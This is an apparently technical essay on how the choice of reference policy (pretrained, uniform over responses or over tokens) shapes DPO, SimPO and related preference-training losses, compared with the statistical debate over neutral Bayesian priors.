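The entropy of a whole response is the expected sum of the entropies at each step, so it grows with length as long as the next token is uncertain. Çağatan and Akgün point out that a policy can raise its entropy term by producing longer responses, and in their online experiments they divide the term by response length to prevent this. Suppose a policy has an average entropy of 1 per token, about the uncertainty of choosing among three equally likely tokens. At β = 0.1, the penalties contribute the following amounts to the objective, in units of reward.

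| Reference | 100-token responses | 200-token responses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over responses (constant omitted) | +10 | +20 | +10 |
| Uniform over tokens | −98 | −196 | −98 |
| Pretrained, identical to the policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These amounts are large, since a reward gap of 10 corresponds to judges preferring one response about 22,000 times as often as the other. A policy that adds 100 tokens at its usual level of uncertainty gains that much when the reference is uniform over responses, and loses almost ten times as much when the reference is uniform over tokens.

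The reference penalises length, even though its own samples average 50,000 tokens, because the policy writes fluent text and the reference produces random tokens. Each fluent token takes the policy further from the reference, so the penalty accumulates over the response. A policy that also produced random tokens would incur no penalty at any length.

The policy can therefore reduce the penalty by making answers shorter or more random. Suppose a good $n$-token answer scores 10 points more than nonsense. The optimal policy gives that answer more probability than all nonsense combined only if $n\log V<10/\beta$, which at β = 0.1 means nine tokens or fewer. For a prompt that needs a longer answer, the optimal policy produces mostly noise, unless there are enormous numbers of good answers or the reward gap is much larger. This optimum exists, unlike the one for an uncapped reference that is uniform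 over responses, but it is no more useful as a chat model.

### The length term in the DPO loss

In offline training, the same difference appears in the margin inside the DPO loss. Write $n_w$ and $n_l$ for the lengths of the preferred and the other response. A reference that is uniform over responses has the same value for both and cancels, which leaves the reference-free loss. One that is uniform over tokens does not cancel:

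$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{V^{-n_w}}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{V^{-n_l}}=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}+\beta\log V\,(n_w-n_l)$$

A length difference of 20 tokens, about fifteen words, is enough to outweigh everything else in the margin. At β = 0.1, it raises or lowers the margin by 21.6. The table shows the loss at the start of training for a model that assigns both responses an average log-probability of −1 per token.

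| Preferred response | Margin, uniform over responses | Loss | Margin, uniform over tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens longer | −2.0 | 2.1 | +19.6 | under 0.00000001 |
| 20 tokens shorter | +2.0 | 0.13 | −19.6 | 19.6 |

When the reference is uniform over tokens, training ignores the pair in which the longer response won, because the loss treats it as already learned. It pushes at nearly full strength on the pair in which the shorter response won, and continues until the log-probability gap between the two responses has grown by almost 200. When the reference is uniform over responses, the imbalance is reversed and about a tenth as large.

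*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) deliberately adds a length term of this form to DPO, to stop it from producing answers much longer than those in its training data. Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha n$ from the reward in the penalised objective and repeat the DPO derivation. The resulting method, R-DPO, adds $\alpha(n_w-n_l)$ to the margin. A larger margin means a smaller gradient, so the term discourages length despite its plus sign. Park and colleagues describe it as a per-example learning rate that is higher when the preferred answer is shorter.

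DPO with a reference that is uniform over tokens therefore contains the R-DPO term with $\alpha=\beta\log V$, or 1.08 at β = 0.1. Park and colleagues used much smaller values of α to bring output lengths close to those of the SFT model, 0.01 on a dialogue dataset and 0.05 on a summarisation dataset. The largest value they tried, 0.5 in further summarisation runs, is less than half of 1.08. Length differences of 20 tokens are common in such data. In the dialogue dataset, response lengths have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, although preferred responses are only four tokens longer than the others on average.

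R-DPO also keeps the SFT model as its reference, but it effectively divides the reference probability of a response by $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ for each token. This factor is about 1.1 when α is 0.01 and β is 0.1. Replacing DPO's reference with one that is uniform over tokens discards the SFT model and makes the factor 50,000.

### SimPO as DPO with a uniform reference

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, handle length by averaging instead, and subtract the target margin γ:

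$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{n_w}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{n_l}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

SimPO generally worked well with β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. These values of β aren't directly comparable with DPO's 0.1 because they multiply the average log-probability per token rather than the sum. For a response of 200 tokens, a β of 2 on the average has the same effect as 0.01 on the sum.

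Meng and colleagues did not derive the loss from a reference policy. They chose the average because it approximates the quantity that guides text generation. They also wanted to avoid a problem with the sum, which is that training has to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to rank a longer preferred response above the rejected one. They took the target margin γ from work on classifiers, where a wider margin between two classes often improves performance on new data.

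Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaDPO*, offer a derivation. Their theorem states that replacing the reference in DPO with "a uniform distribution over the vocabulary" turns the DPO loss into the SimPO loss, with

$$\gamma=\beta\log U(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log U(y_l\mid x).$$

The proof defines $U(y\mid x)$ as $V^{-n}$, which is uniform over tokens. Substituting this gives $\gamma=\beta\log V\,(n_l-n_w)$, which varies with the difference in length between the two responses. It is zero when they are equally long and negative when the preferred response is longer, whereas SimPO uses one positive γ for all pairs.

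Wu and colleagues nevertheless treat γ as a constant. They argue that preferred and rejected responses come from "distinct subsets of the vocabulary" with fixed probabilities, so length does not matter. But two answers to the same prompt usually share many tokens, and a distribution that gave preferred responses a fixed advantage would be neither uniform nor equal to $V^{-n}$. In a remark on the theorem, they add that a reward model's scores determine which response is preferred. That is how the dataset was built, but it doesn't affect the probabilities that a uniform reference assigns.

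The proof then introduces length normalisation by dividing the policy's log-probabilities by length while leaving the reference term as it was. Dividing both gives a correct result. In length-normalised DPO, each log-ratio between policy and reference is an average over the response's tokens. Developers use this version with ordinary references: *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, describes it with β set to 5 and gives a similar reason for averaging, the effect of length on a summed margin. With a reference that is uniform over tokens, the reference terms become

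$$\frac{\beta}{n_w}\log V^{-n_w}-\frac{\beta}{n_l}\log V^{-n_l}=-\beta\log V+\beta\log V=0.$$

The length-normalised reference terms cancel for every pair of responses, whatever their lengths. Length-normalised DPO with a reference uniform over tokens is therefore SimPO with γ = 0.

A reference that is uniform over responses does not cancel out of the length-normalised loss. The constant $-\log N$ appears in both terms, but dividing it by different lengths makes the results unequal. The table shows what each reference adds to the margin.

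| Reference | Ordinary DPO | Length-normalised DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform over $N$ responses | 0 | $\beta\log N\,(1/n_w-1/n_l)$ |
| Uniform over tokens | $\beta\log V\,(n_w-n_l)$ | 0 |

The lost term can be large. It is −36 when the limit is 1,000 tokens, β = 2, the preferred response has 120 tokens and the rejected one has 100. So deleting the reference from the code implies a reference that is uniform over responses if the loss sums log-probabilities, as in CPO, and uniform over tokens if it averages them, as in SimPO.

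The connection is looser for SimPO than for CPO, because deriving length-normalised DPO from the KL-penalised objective takes an extra step. Çağatan and Akgün regard SimPO's length normalisation and γ as empirical additions, and they call the normalisation in DPO a practical fix too. The arithmetic supports them against Wu and colleagues on γ. It also largely supports them on length normalisation, since the exact cancellation starts from a loss that is already normalised. AlphaDPO does not depend on the theorem, because Wu and colleagues tune γ as a constant and add a term that varies from pair to pair.

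### What the target margin does

If a uniform reference gives γ = 0, a positive γ needs another justification, though it does appear to improve results. Meng and colleagues report length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT-4 model compares a chat model's answers with reference answers. Setting γ to zero lowered the rate from 21.5% to 16.8% for a model they had fine-tuned from Mistral 7B's base version, and from 32.1% to 30.9% for one that started from its instruction-tuned version.

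*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives SimPO's gradient and finds that training keeps separating two responses after the preferred one has become more likely. The push falls to half its maximum when the gap in average log-probability reaches γ/β and fades gradually beyond that, rather than ending at γ/β as the paper states. At β = 2 and γ = 1, the halfway point is a gap of 0.5 per token. For two 200-token responses, that gap makes the preferred one $e^{100}$ times as likely as the other.

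γ makes little sense as a description of how people judge. SimPO subtracts γ from whichever response won, so with equal rewards and γ = 1, the formula gives each response a 27% chance of being preferred, and the two chances add up to only 54%. Meng and colleagues note that extensions of the Bradley-Terry model include a similar term for home advantage in sport, but the home team is known before the match.

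Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, found that performance fell steadily as they added a larger margin to ordinary DPO. They reasoned that a margin useful in itself would have helped there too, so the margin in SimPO must substitute for the missing reference. They imagine a reference policy whose average log-probability per token is higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one by γ/β in every training pair. With that reference, length-normalised DPO becomes SimPO.

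This algebra is correct, but the imagined reference is not uniform, because it already ranks every training pair correctly. For some datasets, it cannot exist. If judges preferred A to B, B to C and A to C, gaps of 0.5 in the first two comparisons add up to a gap of 1.0 in the third, so the third cannot also be 0.5.

Çağatan and Akgün suggest, more modestly, that γ is a fixed substitute for the margin that a reference supplies in DPO. Meng and colleagues write that margin as $\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)$, which differs from pair to pair, and suggest that it is why adding γ did not help DPO in their tests. A constant can match the margin's typical size but carries no information about any particular pair. It may also have the wrong sign, since SFT models often rank the rejected response above the preferred one.

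In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept the conclusion of Wu and colleagues that γ stands for a reference, and write it as the difference between the reference's two length-normalised log-probabilities. This difference is zero for a reference that is uniform over tokens. They use this formula to argue that the best γ depends on how far apart the rewards in a dataset are. In their experiments with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, lowering γ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3% to 49% on data with small reward gaps, but lowered it from 31% to 30% on data with large gaps. However, they set β to 2 for the small-gap data and 10 for the large-gap data, so γ/β fell from 3 to 0.5 in the small-gap runs and from 0.6 to 0.1 in the large-gap runs. A target of 3 requires tokens to be on average 20 times as likely in the preferred response, so the 3% win rate may be due more to an extreme setting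 than to the type of data.

### Dependence on the tokenizer

Both uniform references also depend on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Suppose one tokenizer has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and encodes a 100-word answer in 130 tokens. Another treats each byte as a token, so its vocabulary has 257 entries including the end token, and it encodes the same answer in about 600 tokens. At β = 0.1, the length penalty for a reference that is uniform over tokens is about 141 with the first tokenizer and 333 with the second. The average length of the reference's own samples changes even more, from 50,000 tokens (perhaps 250,000 characters) to 257 bytes.

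A reference that is uniform over responses gives every sequence of tokens the same weight, so it is not uniform over texts. If a vocabulary contains "cat", "ca", "at" and the three single letters, four different sequences spell "cat". That text then has four times the weight of a text that only one sequence can produce. Adding a token to the vocabulary changes the weights.

SimPO also depends on the tokenizer, because it averages log-probability over tokens. A gap of 0.5 per token is a total log-probability gap of 65 over the first tokenizer's 130 tokens, but 300 over the 600 bytes. With the same β and γ, SimPO therefore requires a much larger separation between the same two answers when they are split into bytes.

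## Whether any prior is neutral: the debate in statistics

A uniform reference changes with the tokenizer because giving everything equal weight requires deciding what counts as one thing. Bayesian statistics has the same difficulty. Statisticians have argued for about two centuries over whether a flat prior is the honest choice when an analyst knows nothing in particular about a quantity.

### The principle of indifference

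The oldest rule for choosing a prior is the principle of indifference, which statisticians associate with Pierre-Simon Laplace. If there is no reason to think one possibility is more likely than another, the rule gives them equal probabilities. It works well for dice and cards, where everyone agrees on the list of possibilities.

A uniform prior gives each possibility the same probability, but it is not always obvious how to list the possibilities. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules* (Kass and Wasserman, 1996) repeats an example about the star Sirius. Either there is life in orbit around Sirius or there is not, so a uniform prior gives life a probability of 1/2. But one can also list three possibilities: life, planets without life, and no planets. Life then gets a probability of 1/3, although nobody has learned anything about Sirius.

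Kass and Wasserman don't think this is a serious problem in practice, because scientists use judgement to pick a level of detail that suits the question. They add that, according to the historian Stephen Stigler, Laplace assumed the problem had already been set up so that the outcomes were equally likely. This is a reasonable defence of the rule as a tool, but it means that scientists have to make that judgement before they can apply the rule.

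Continuous quantities have no natural list of possibilities. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $p$. If $p$ is uniform between 0 and 1, it is as likely to be below 1/2 as above. But someone might describe the same coin by its chance of landing heads twice in a row, $p^2$. If $p^2$ is uniform between 0 and 1 instead, then $p$ is below 1/2 with probability only 1/4, since $p<1/2$ means $p^2<1/4$.

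Joseph Bertrand's chord paradox is the best-known puzzle of this kind. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle and then pick a chord of the circle at random. What is the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle? Cut the Knot's *Bertrand's Paradox* sets out three ways of picking the chord, each of which makes something uniform:

- If the chord's ends are uniform on the circumference, place one end at a corner of the triangle. The chord is longer than a side when its other end falls on the opposite third of the circumference, so the chance is 1/3.
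- If the chord's midpoint is uniform over the area of the circle, the chord is longer when the midpoint lies within half a radius of the centre. That region has a quarter of the area, so the chance is 1/4.
- If the chord's distance from the centre is uniform, the chord is longer when that distance is less than half a radius, and the chance is 1/2.

Shackel argues in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* that there are only two ways to avoid the contradiction. We can say that Bertrand treated several different problems as one, or show that there was a single well-posed problem.

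The physicist Edwin Jaynes took the second course. Bertrand's question does not mention the circle's orientation, size or position, so Jaynes argued in 1973 that the answer should stay the same when any of them changes. He concluded that these symmetries leave only one solution, 1/2, and that an experiment had confirmed it. Alon Drory disputes this in a paper that R-bloggers' *failures and uses of Jaynes' principle of transformation groups* (2015) quotes. He argues that the same three symmetries can produce all three of the classical answers, and others too. If so, symmetry doesn't settle the question without some assumption about how the chords arise.

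### A coin that lands tails ten times

The choice of description affects the conclusions as well as the prior. Suppose the coin with unknown $p$ lands tails on all ten tosses. Three priors that could each be called neutral lead to different conclusions about the coin.

| Prior | Density over $p$ | Posterior density after ten tails | Posterior mean of $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in $p$ | constant | $\propto(1-p)^{10}$ | 1/12 |
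| Jeffreys's prior | $\propto p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{-1/2}$ | $\propto p^{-1/2}(1-p)^{9.5}$ | 1/22 |
| Flat in the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | $\propto p^{-1}(1-p)^{-1}$ | $\propto p^{-1}(1-p)^{9}$, improper | none |

All three priors have the form $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{a-1}$, which has the same effect on the mean as adding $a$ imaginary heads and $a$ imaginary tails to the data. The mean is therefore 1/12 (one head in twelve tosses) when $a=1$ and 1/22 (half a head in eleven tosses) when $a=1/2$.

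A prior that is flat in the log-odds adds no imaginary tosses, which is a reason to call it the most neutral of the three. Kass and Wasserman note that Melvin Novick and Jack Hall proposed it in 1965 as an "indifference prior", partly because one head and one tail are enough to give a proper posterior. After ten tails and no heads, however, the posterior is still improper. Its density grows like $1/p$ near zero, so the area under it is infinite and it gives no probabilities.

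An analyst might try to avoid the problem by limiting the log-odds to a wide range. Berger (2006), in *The Case for Objective Bayesian Analysis*, warns against this because the answer may then depend on the limits. Here, the posterior mean of $p$ is about 1/72 if the log-odds must lie between −10 and 10, but about 1/172 if they must lie between −20 and 20, even though both ranges include every coin anyone is likely to meet.

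### Rules for choosing a prior, and what they assume

Jeffreys (1946), in *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems*, proposed a rule that gives equivalent priors under any smooth description of the parameter. It uses the Fisher information $I(\theta)$, which measures how well data from a given experiment can distinguish nearby values of a parameter $\theta$. Jeffreys's prior is proportional to its square root. If another analyst describes the same parameter as $\phi$, the Fisher information changes so that

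$$\sqrt{I(\phi)}=\sqrt{I(\theta)}\,\left|\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}\right|.$$

A probability density changes in the same way when the description changes, so the two analysts get the same distribution. For a coin toss, $I(p)=1/(p(1-p))$, and its square root gives the prior in the table.

Jeffreys' rule removes the dependence on how the analyst describes the parameter, but the prior it gives depends on the design of the experiment. Suppose an analyst tosses a coin ten times and sees a single head, on the last toss. If the plan was to toss ten times, the posterior mean is 1.5/11, or 13.6%. If the plan was to stop at the first head, the Fisher information is different, so the rule gives the prior $p^{-1}(1-p)^{-1/2}$, and the same tosses lead to a posterior mean of 1/10.5, or 9.5%. Berger accepts this kind of dependence as a necessary drawback of objectivity and says that it makes very little difference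 in practice, though this is more plausible for large samples than for ten tosses.

Jeffreys did not always follow his own rule. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation σ, the rule gives a prior proportional to $1/\sigma^2$. Extended to several means, it oddly implies that an analyst with 30 observations would be no less certain about a given mean when estimating ten means than when estimating one. Jeffreys therefore treated the means and σ separately, and used $1/\sigma$. Kass and Wasserman also describe how his view of what such priors are changed. In 1931 he wrote that given data support one and only one probability for a proposition. By the 1950s he thought that several methods might prove equally good, and that scientists could choose among them by international agreement, as they had chosen units of measurement.

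Jaynes worked on two other approaches, symmetry and maximum entropy. Under the symmetry approach, the prior must stay the same under any change that turns the problem into an equivalent one. If there are finitely many possibilities and any relabelling of them leaves the problem unchanged, the prior must be uniform.

The maximum entropy approach chooses the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what the analyst knows. Without any such knowledge, the chosen distribution on a finite set is uniform. If the analyst knows only the average of some quantity $X$, the distribution is proportional to $\exp(\lambda X)$, where $\lambda$ depends on that average. The optimal policy under an entropy bonus has the same form, with the reward as $X$ and $1/\beta$ as $\lambda$.

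On a continuous space, entropy has no meaning independent of the description. To define it, the analyst must first choose a base measure $\mu$, which fixes what counts as evenly spread:

$$H_\mu(g)=-\int g(\theta)\log\frac{g(\theta)}{\mu(\theta)}\,d\theta$$

Kass and Wasserman call this solution "rather circular", because choosing a base measure is almost as hard as choosing a prior. They point out that the finite case also has a base measure, the uniform one, which is left implicit in the entropy formula. For example, maximum entropy over the six faces of a die gives each face a probability of 1/6. But an observer can also record whether the visible spots on the sides total less than, the same as, or more than the number on top. There are fourteen possible combinations of top face and comparison, so maximum entropy gives each of them 1/14. Since fourteen is not a multiple of six, some faces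 are now more probable than others.

In 1979, José Bernardo proposed choosing the prior that maximizes the expected KL divergence between the posterior and the prior as the number of observations grows, so that the data contribute as much information as possible. Statisticians call this a reference prior, a name unrelated to reference policies. On a finite set, the reference prior is uniform. For a single continuous parameter, under regularity conditions, it is Jeffreys's prior.

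The prior that Bernardo's method produces also depends on which quantity the analyst wants to estimate. For a normal distribution, the reference prior for the mean differs from the one for the mean divided by the standard deviation. Bernardo explains in *Non-informative priors do not exist* (Irony and Singpurwalla, 1997), a dialogue with him, that he made the prior depend on the quantity because of paradoxes from the early 1970s. They showed that two legitimate ways of estimating the same quantity could disagree under a standard prior, so no single prior could serve every question about a model.

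One of Bernardo's examples concerns many unknown means. Suppose 100 means are all zero, and a scientist measures each one once with a standard error of 1. The squares of the measurements will add up to about 100. Under a flat prior on the means, the posterior estimate of the sum of the squared means is that total plus the number of means, or about 200, with a standard deviation of about 24, although the true sum is zero. A prior that is flat on each mean is far from neutral about their combined size, because nearly all the volume of a 100-dimensional space lies far from its centre. Bernardo says that a proper but very wide normal prior has the same fault.

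### The case against such priors and the case for them

Most of Irony and Singpurwalla's dialogue is Bernardo's defence of his priors, though he concedes the point in its title: "Any prior reflects some form of knowledge." He treats his priors as positive functions that an analyst puts into Bayes' theorem to find out what one could conclude if the data dominated one's prior beliefs. He does not think that they describe ignorance or that anyone should read them as probability distributions. In his handbook chapter *Reference Analysis* (2005), he also warns that careless flat priors often hide unwarranted assumptions that may dominate or even invalidate an analysis.

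Subjectivists object to the search for a neutral prior because they hold that a prior should state what the analyst believes, not what follows from the design of an experiment. Goldstein (2006), in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, argues that the subjectivist approach is the only feasible one for many important practical problems and has an essential role in scientific work. In comments on this article and Berger's, which appeared together, O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", though he admitted to choosing dramatic language on purpose, and Fienberg, in *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?*, wrote of "the fruitless search for the objective prior".

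Berger's defence is more modest than these replies might suggest. He thinks no completely coherent objective method for learning from data is possible. For a well-defined problem, such as estimating one correlation, he thinks statisticians can often find a best prior and should use it. For other problems, including most comparisons between models, he would settle for an agreed convention.

Berger's main evidence is practical. A psychiatrist asked him how to put error bounds on the chance that a patient with a positive test has the disease, when every rate in the calculation comes from a small sample. Berger suggested Jeffreys's priors. In one simulated setting with samples of 20, the resulting intervals missed the true value 4.7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. A standard non-Bayesian method based on log-odds missed it only 0.2% of the time, so its intervals were much too conservative.

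Berger also doubts that subjectivists can do what they recommend. He worked on a fuel economy model with about 3,000 parameters. There were effectively no data for some of them, so the team had to ask engineers for their beliefs. The engineers had statistical training, but at first they gave distributions so narrow that different experts' distributions hardly ever overlapped. This is a good argument against relying on beliefs that people cannot state accurately, but it does not make the alternative neutral. Berger agrees that no data analysis is truly objective in a philosophical sense.

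Kass and Wasserman report that by the mid-1990s statisticians had largely adopted this position, rarely claiming that a prior was truly uninformative and instead comparing priors by their practical results. They liken such a prior to "a default option in a computer package", for use when there is no better information. They also warn that no default is safe when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns.

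### Stone's example of a flat prior over strings

Most of these disputes concern unknown numbers, such as the bias of a coin. In 1976 Mervyn Stone published an example closer to language models, in which the unknown is a string of symbols.

A path is a sequence of steps north, south, east or west. When a step directly undoes the one before it, both disappear from the path. Someone adds one more step to a long path, choosing among the four directions at random with equal chances. One direction undoes the last step and shortens the path, while the other three lengthen it, so the chance that the new step lengthened the path is 3/4, whatever the original path was.

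Now suppose a statistician sees only the result and wants to infer the original path. If the result ends in "north, north", there are four candidates. The original may have been one step shorter than the result, with the new step adding the final "north". Or it may have been one step longer, with an extra step north, east or west at the end that the new step cancelled. Each candidate had a 1/4 chance of producing this result, so a flat prior over paths gives each a posterior probability of 1/4. The path got longer in only one of the four, so the statistician puts the probability of lengthening at 1/4, whatever the result.

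Kass and Wasserman describe the example in terms of cancellation, so their figures are reversed. R-bloggers' *the Flatland paradox* describes it in terms of length, and notes that the two figures don't come from a joint probability distribution, because the flat prior is improper. The conflict still affects anyone who acts on the posterior. A statistician who believed the posterior would consider 3 to 1 fair odds against lengthening. An opponent who bet a dollar on lengthening at those odds every time would gain two dollars per bet on average, whatever the original path.

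A flat prior over paths favours longer ones before the statistician sees any data, because each additional step triples the number of possible paths. Paths of eleven steps together receive three times as much weight as paths of ten.

Limiting the length makes the prior proper and removes the contradiction, but in an unhelpful way. Kass and Wasserman describe what happens when the flat prior covers all paths up to some large maximum. About two thirds of the results then have either the maximum length or one step more. For such a result only the shorter candidate is possible, so the posterior is certain that the path grew. In the remaining third of cases the posterior still says 1/4. The average is

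$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{4}=\tfrac{3}{4},$$

which is the correct overall figure, although it comes from two very different answers. Most of the results lie at a limit that the statistician chose for convenience. A reference that is uniform over responses has the same fault in a more extreme form.

Weighting each path by $3^{-n}$, where $n$ is its number of steps, works better. This discount offsets the growth in the number of paths, so every length has the same total weight. The shorter candidate then has three times the combined weight of the other three, so the posterior probability of lengthening is 3/4 for every long path. The reference that is uniform over tokens makes a similar correction.

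These weights still sum to infinity, so the prior is still improper, but the conflict is gone. According to Wallstrom, in *The marginalization paradox does not*, inconsistencies like the one in Stone's example helped convince most statisticians that they had to abandon improper priors. Kass and Wasserman think that impropriety is not the main practical problem, since a very diffuse proper prior is likely to cause similar trouble. Druilhet (2017) blames the flat prior, which does not suit the structure of a space of paths, and replaces it with another improper prior based on Bernardo's method. The arithmetic above supports that diagnosis.

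### What this implies for reference policies

The closest link between this debate and preference training is the base measure, which under the KL penalty is the reference policy. Replacing the penalty with a plain entropy bonus leaves an implicit base measure that gives every string of tokens equal weight.

Jaynes's symmetry argument justifies a uniform prior by assuming that relabelling the possibilities should not change their distribution. This assumption is sensible when the possibilities differ only in their labels, but it is strange for text, because it treats an essay and a random string of tokens as interchangeable before the reward is applied.

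Even among sensible responses, a uniform reference favors some meanings over others. Suppose a user asks whether a shop is open, and the only possible responses are "Yes", "It is", "Yes, it is" and "No". A uniform reference gives yes a probability of 75%, only because three of the four responses mean yes. If judges have no preference among the four, the optimal policy under an entropy bonus gives yes the same probability.

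The share changes with the meaning of "uniform":

| What is uniform | Chance of yes |
|---|---|
| The four responses | 75% |
| The choice of each token | about 50% |
| The meanings "yes" and "no" | 50% |
| The meanings "yes", "no" and "I don't know" | 33% |

The token figure assumes that "Yes" and "No" are single tokens and covers only these four responses. The longer ways of saying yes then have almost no weight. The last two rows show the same problem as the example of life around Sirius. A developer who wants a reference that is uniform over meanings has to decide which meanings exist.

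In the example, the effect is easy to overcome. At β = 0.1, "No" needs a reward advantage of only $0.1\log 3$, or 0.11, to become as likely as the three other responses together, which means judges would have to prefer it 53% of the time. But the number of possible phrasings multiplies with length. If a piece of advice takes ten sentences and each has three acceptable wordings, there are 59,049 versions of it. A response with only one acceptable wording, such as a telephone number, then needs an advantage of 1.1 to be as likely as all of them together, which means judges would have to prefer it 75% of the time. An entropy bonus therefore favours content that can be worded in many ways, and vague advice usually has more versions than an exact answer.

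A pretrained reference weights phrasings by what the model learned from its training text and example answers, rather than equally, so the total probability it gives to phrasings of "yes" could be almost anything. It is no more neutral than a uniform reference, and nobody in the statistical debate offers a rule that would make it neutral.

### Where the comparison with priors fails

Korbak and colleagues set out exact algebra that treats a reference policy as a Bayesian prior, but the statisticians in this debate were arguing about a different kind of prior. Theirs describes an unknown feature of the world, such as the bias of a coin, and is used to derive predictions about future tosses. A reference policy is a distribution over the outputs themselves.

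A uniform distribution over outputs can differ greatly from a uniform distribution over parameters, even for a coin. If every sequence of eleven tosses has the same probability, then after ten tails the two remaining sequences are equally likely, so the chance of heads on the next toss is still 1/2. With longer sequences, it would be 1/2 even after a million tails. A uniform distribution over sequences is the same as complete certainty that the coin is fair, and no data can change it. With a flat prior on the coin's bias, the chance of heads after ten tails is instead 1/12. So arguments for flatness over parameters don't carry over to flatness over outputs, and can even count against it. Jeffreys's rule doesn't directly apply to a list of responses either, since it needs a continuous parameter and a model of how data depend on it.

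Data also have different effects in the two settings. If a coin lands heads 100 times in 1,000 tosses, the posterior mean is 0.1008 under a flat prior and 0.1004 under Jeffreys's. The difference was clear after ten tosses but is now tiny, because each toss adds evidence while the prior stays fixed. Berger suggests running an analysis with an objective prior first, partly to see whether the data will outweigh the prior.

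A poor default prior is a problem mainly in small samples, but a poor reference policy remains a problem however much preference data there is. More data make the estimate of the reward more accurate but do not make the reward larger. If the reward gap between two responses is 1, it is still 1 after a million comparisons, and at a fixed β it changes the reference's odds by the same factor as before. A developer who wants to reduce the reference's influence has to lower β.

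The purposes also differ. Bernardo wants a prior that lets the data dominate, and statisticians who use one usually hope it will have little effect on the result. Developers who penalise departures from an SFT model want the reference to have an effect. They are not expressing a belief that the SFT model's usual answers are right, so a subjectivist's complaint that the reference misstates someone's beliefs would not apply. For the same reason, looking like an admission of ignorance does not make a uniform reference any better. Developers usually know a good deal about which responses are nonsense before they collect any comparisons, and with a uniform reference the model has to relearn all of it from the reward.

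## Formal arguments for and against a pretrained reference

A pretrained reference affects the trained policy no matter how much preference data there is. The argument against using one is that it passes on the SFT model's leanings, including those that judges do not share. But its probabilities also contain nearly all the information about fluent text that is available in training, which is the argument for using it. Theorems support both arguments, but only under assumptions that limit where they apply.

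### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model's answers should reflect how people's preferences are split, not only what the majority prefers. Suppose a user asks for a drink suggestion, the only possible responses are "coffee" and "tea", and 60% of judges prefer coffee. A reward model that has learned this perfectly gives coffee a reward that is log 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than tea's. The KL-penalised optimum then multiplies the reference's odds on coffee by $1.5^{1/\beta}$.

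| Coffee's share under the reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (uniform) | 60% | 98.3% |
| 99% | 99.3% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |

At β = 1, a reference that strongly favours coffee cuts tea from 40% to 0.7%. One that strongly favours tea nearly eliminates coffee, the majority's choice. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this bias "preference collapse". Better preference data would not help, because the reward model in this example is already perfect. They also show that other divergences in the same family (f-divergences) have the same bias.

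A uniform reference reproduces the judges' split only when β is 1. At β = 0.1, tea gets 1.7%, so a developer who drops the pretrained reference but keeps β low will still lose most of the minority view.

Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities under a Llama-2-7B reference. One response usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is the cause, since a response's probability shrinks with every token. If so, the finding is less alarming, because a long and a short recommendation of tea can differ in probability by a factor of millions while expressing the same opinion. A lopsided split between two responses therefore does not show that the model has dropped an opinion.

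### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues look for a penalty that would make the policy match the judges. They call a policy preference matching if it gives each response a probability proportional to $e^{r}$, so that the odds between any two responses equal the odds that judges prefer one to the other. With $k$ possible responses, the problem is to find a function $R$ such that this policy maximises

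$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i\big(r_i+R(\pi_i)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i=1.$$

At the maximum, $r_i+R(\pi_i)+\pi_iR'(\pi_i)$ must be the same for every response. Under the matching policy, $r_i$ equals $\log\pi_i$ plus a constant, so $R(\pi)+\pi R'(\pi)$ must equal $-\log\pi$ plus a constant. The left side is the derivative of $\pi R(\pi)$, and integrating gives

$$R(\pi)=-\log\pi+C_1+\frac{C_2}{\pi}.$$

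The last two terms have no effect because their averages are $C_1$ and $kC_2$ for any policy. The average of $-\log\pi$ is the entropy, so the only penalty of this kind that matches preferences is an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 1, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform distribution at β = 1.

The result assumes that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the optimum. Xiao and colleagues want the policy to match judges' preferences only where there is no single correct answer. This restriction is sensible because if 10% of judges prefer a wrong date to the right one, a matching policy gives the wrong date 10% of the time.

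Matching responses also does not guarantee matching opinions, because an opinion that can be worded in more ways still gets more probability, as in the shop example.

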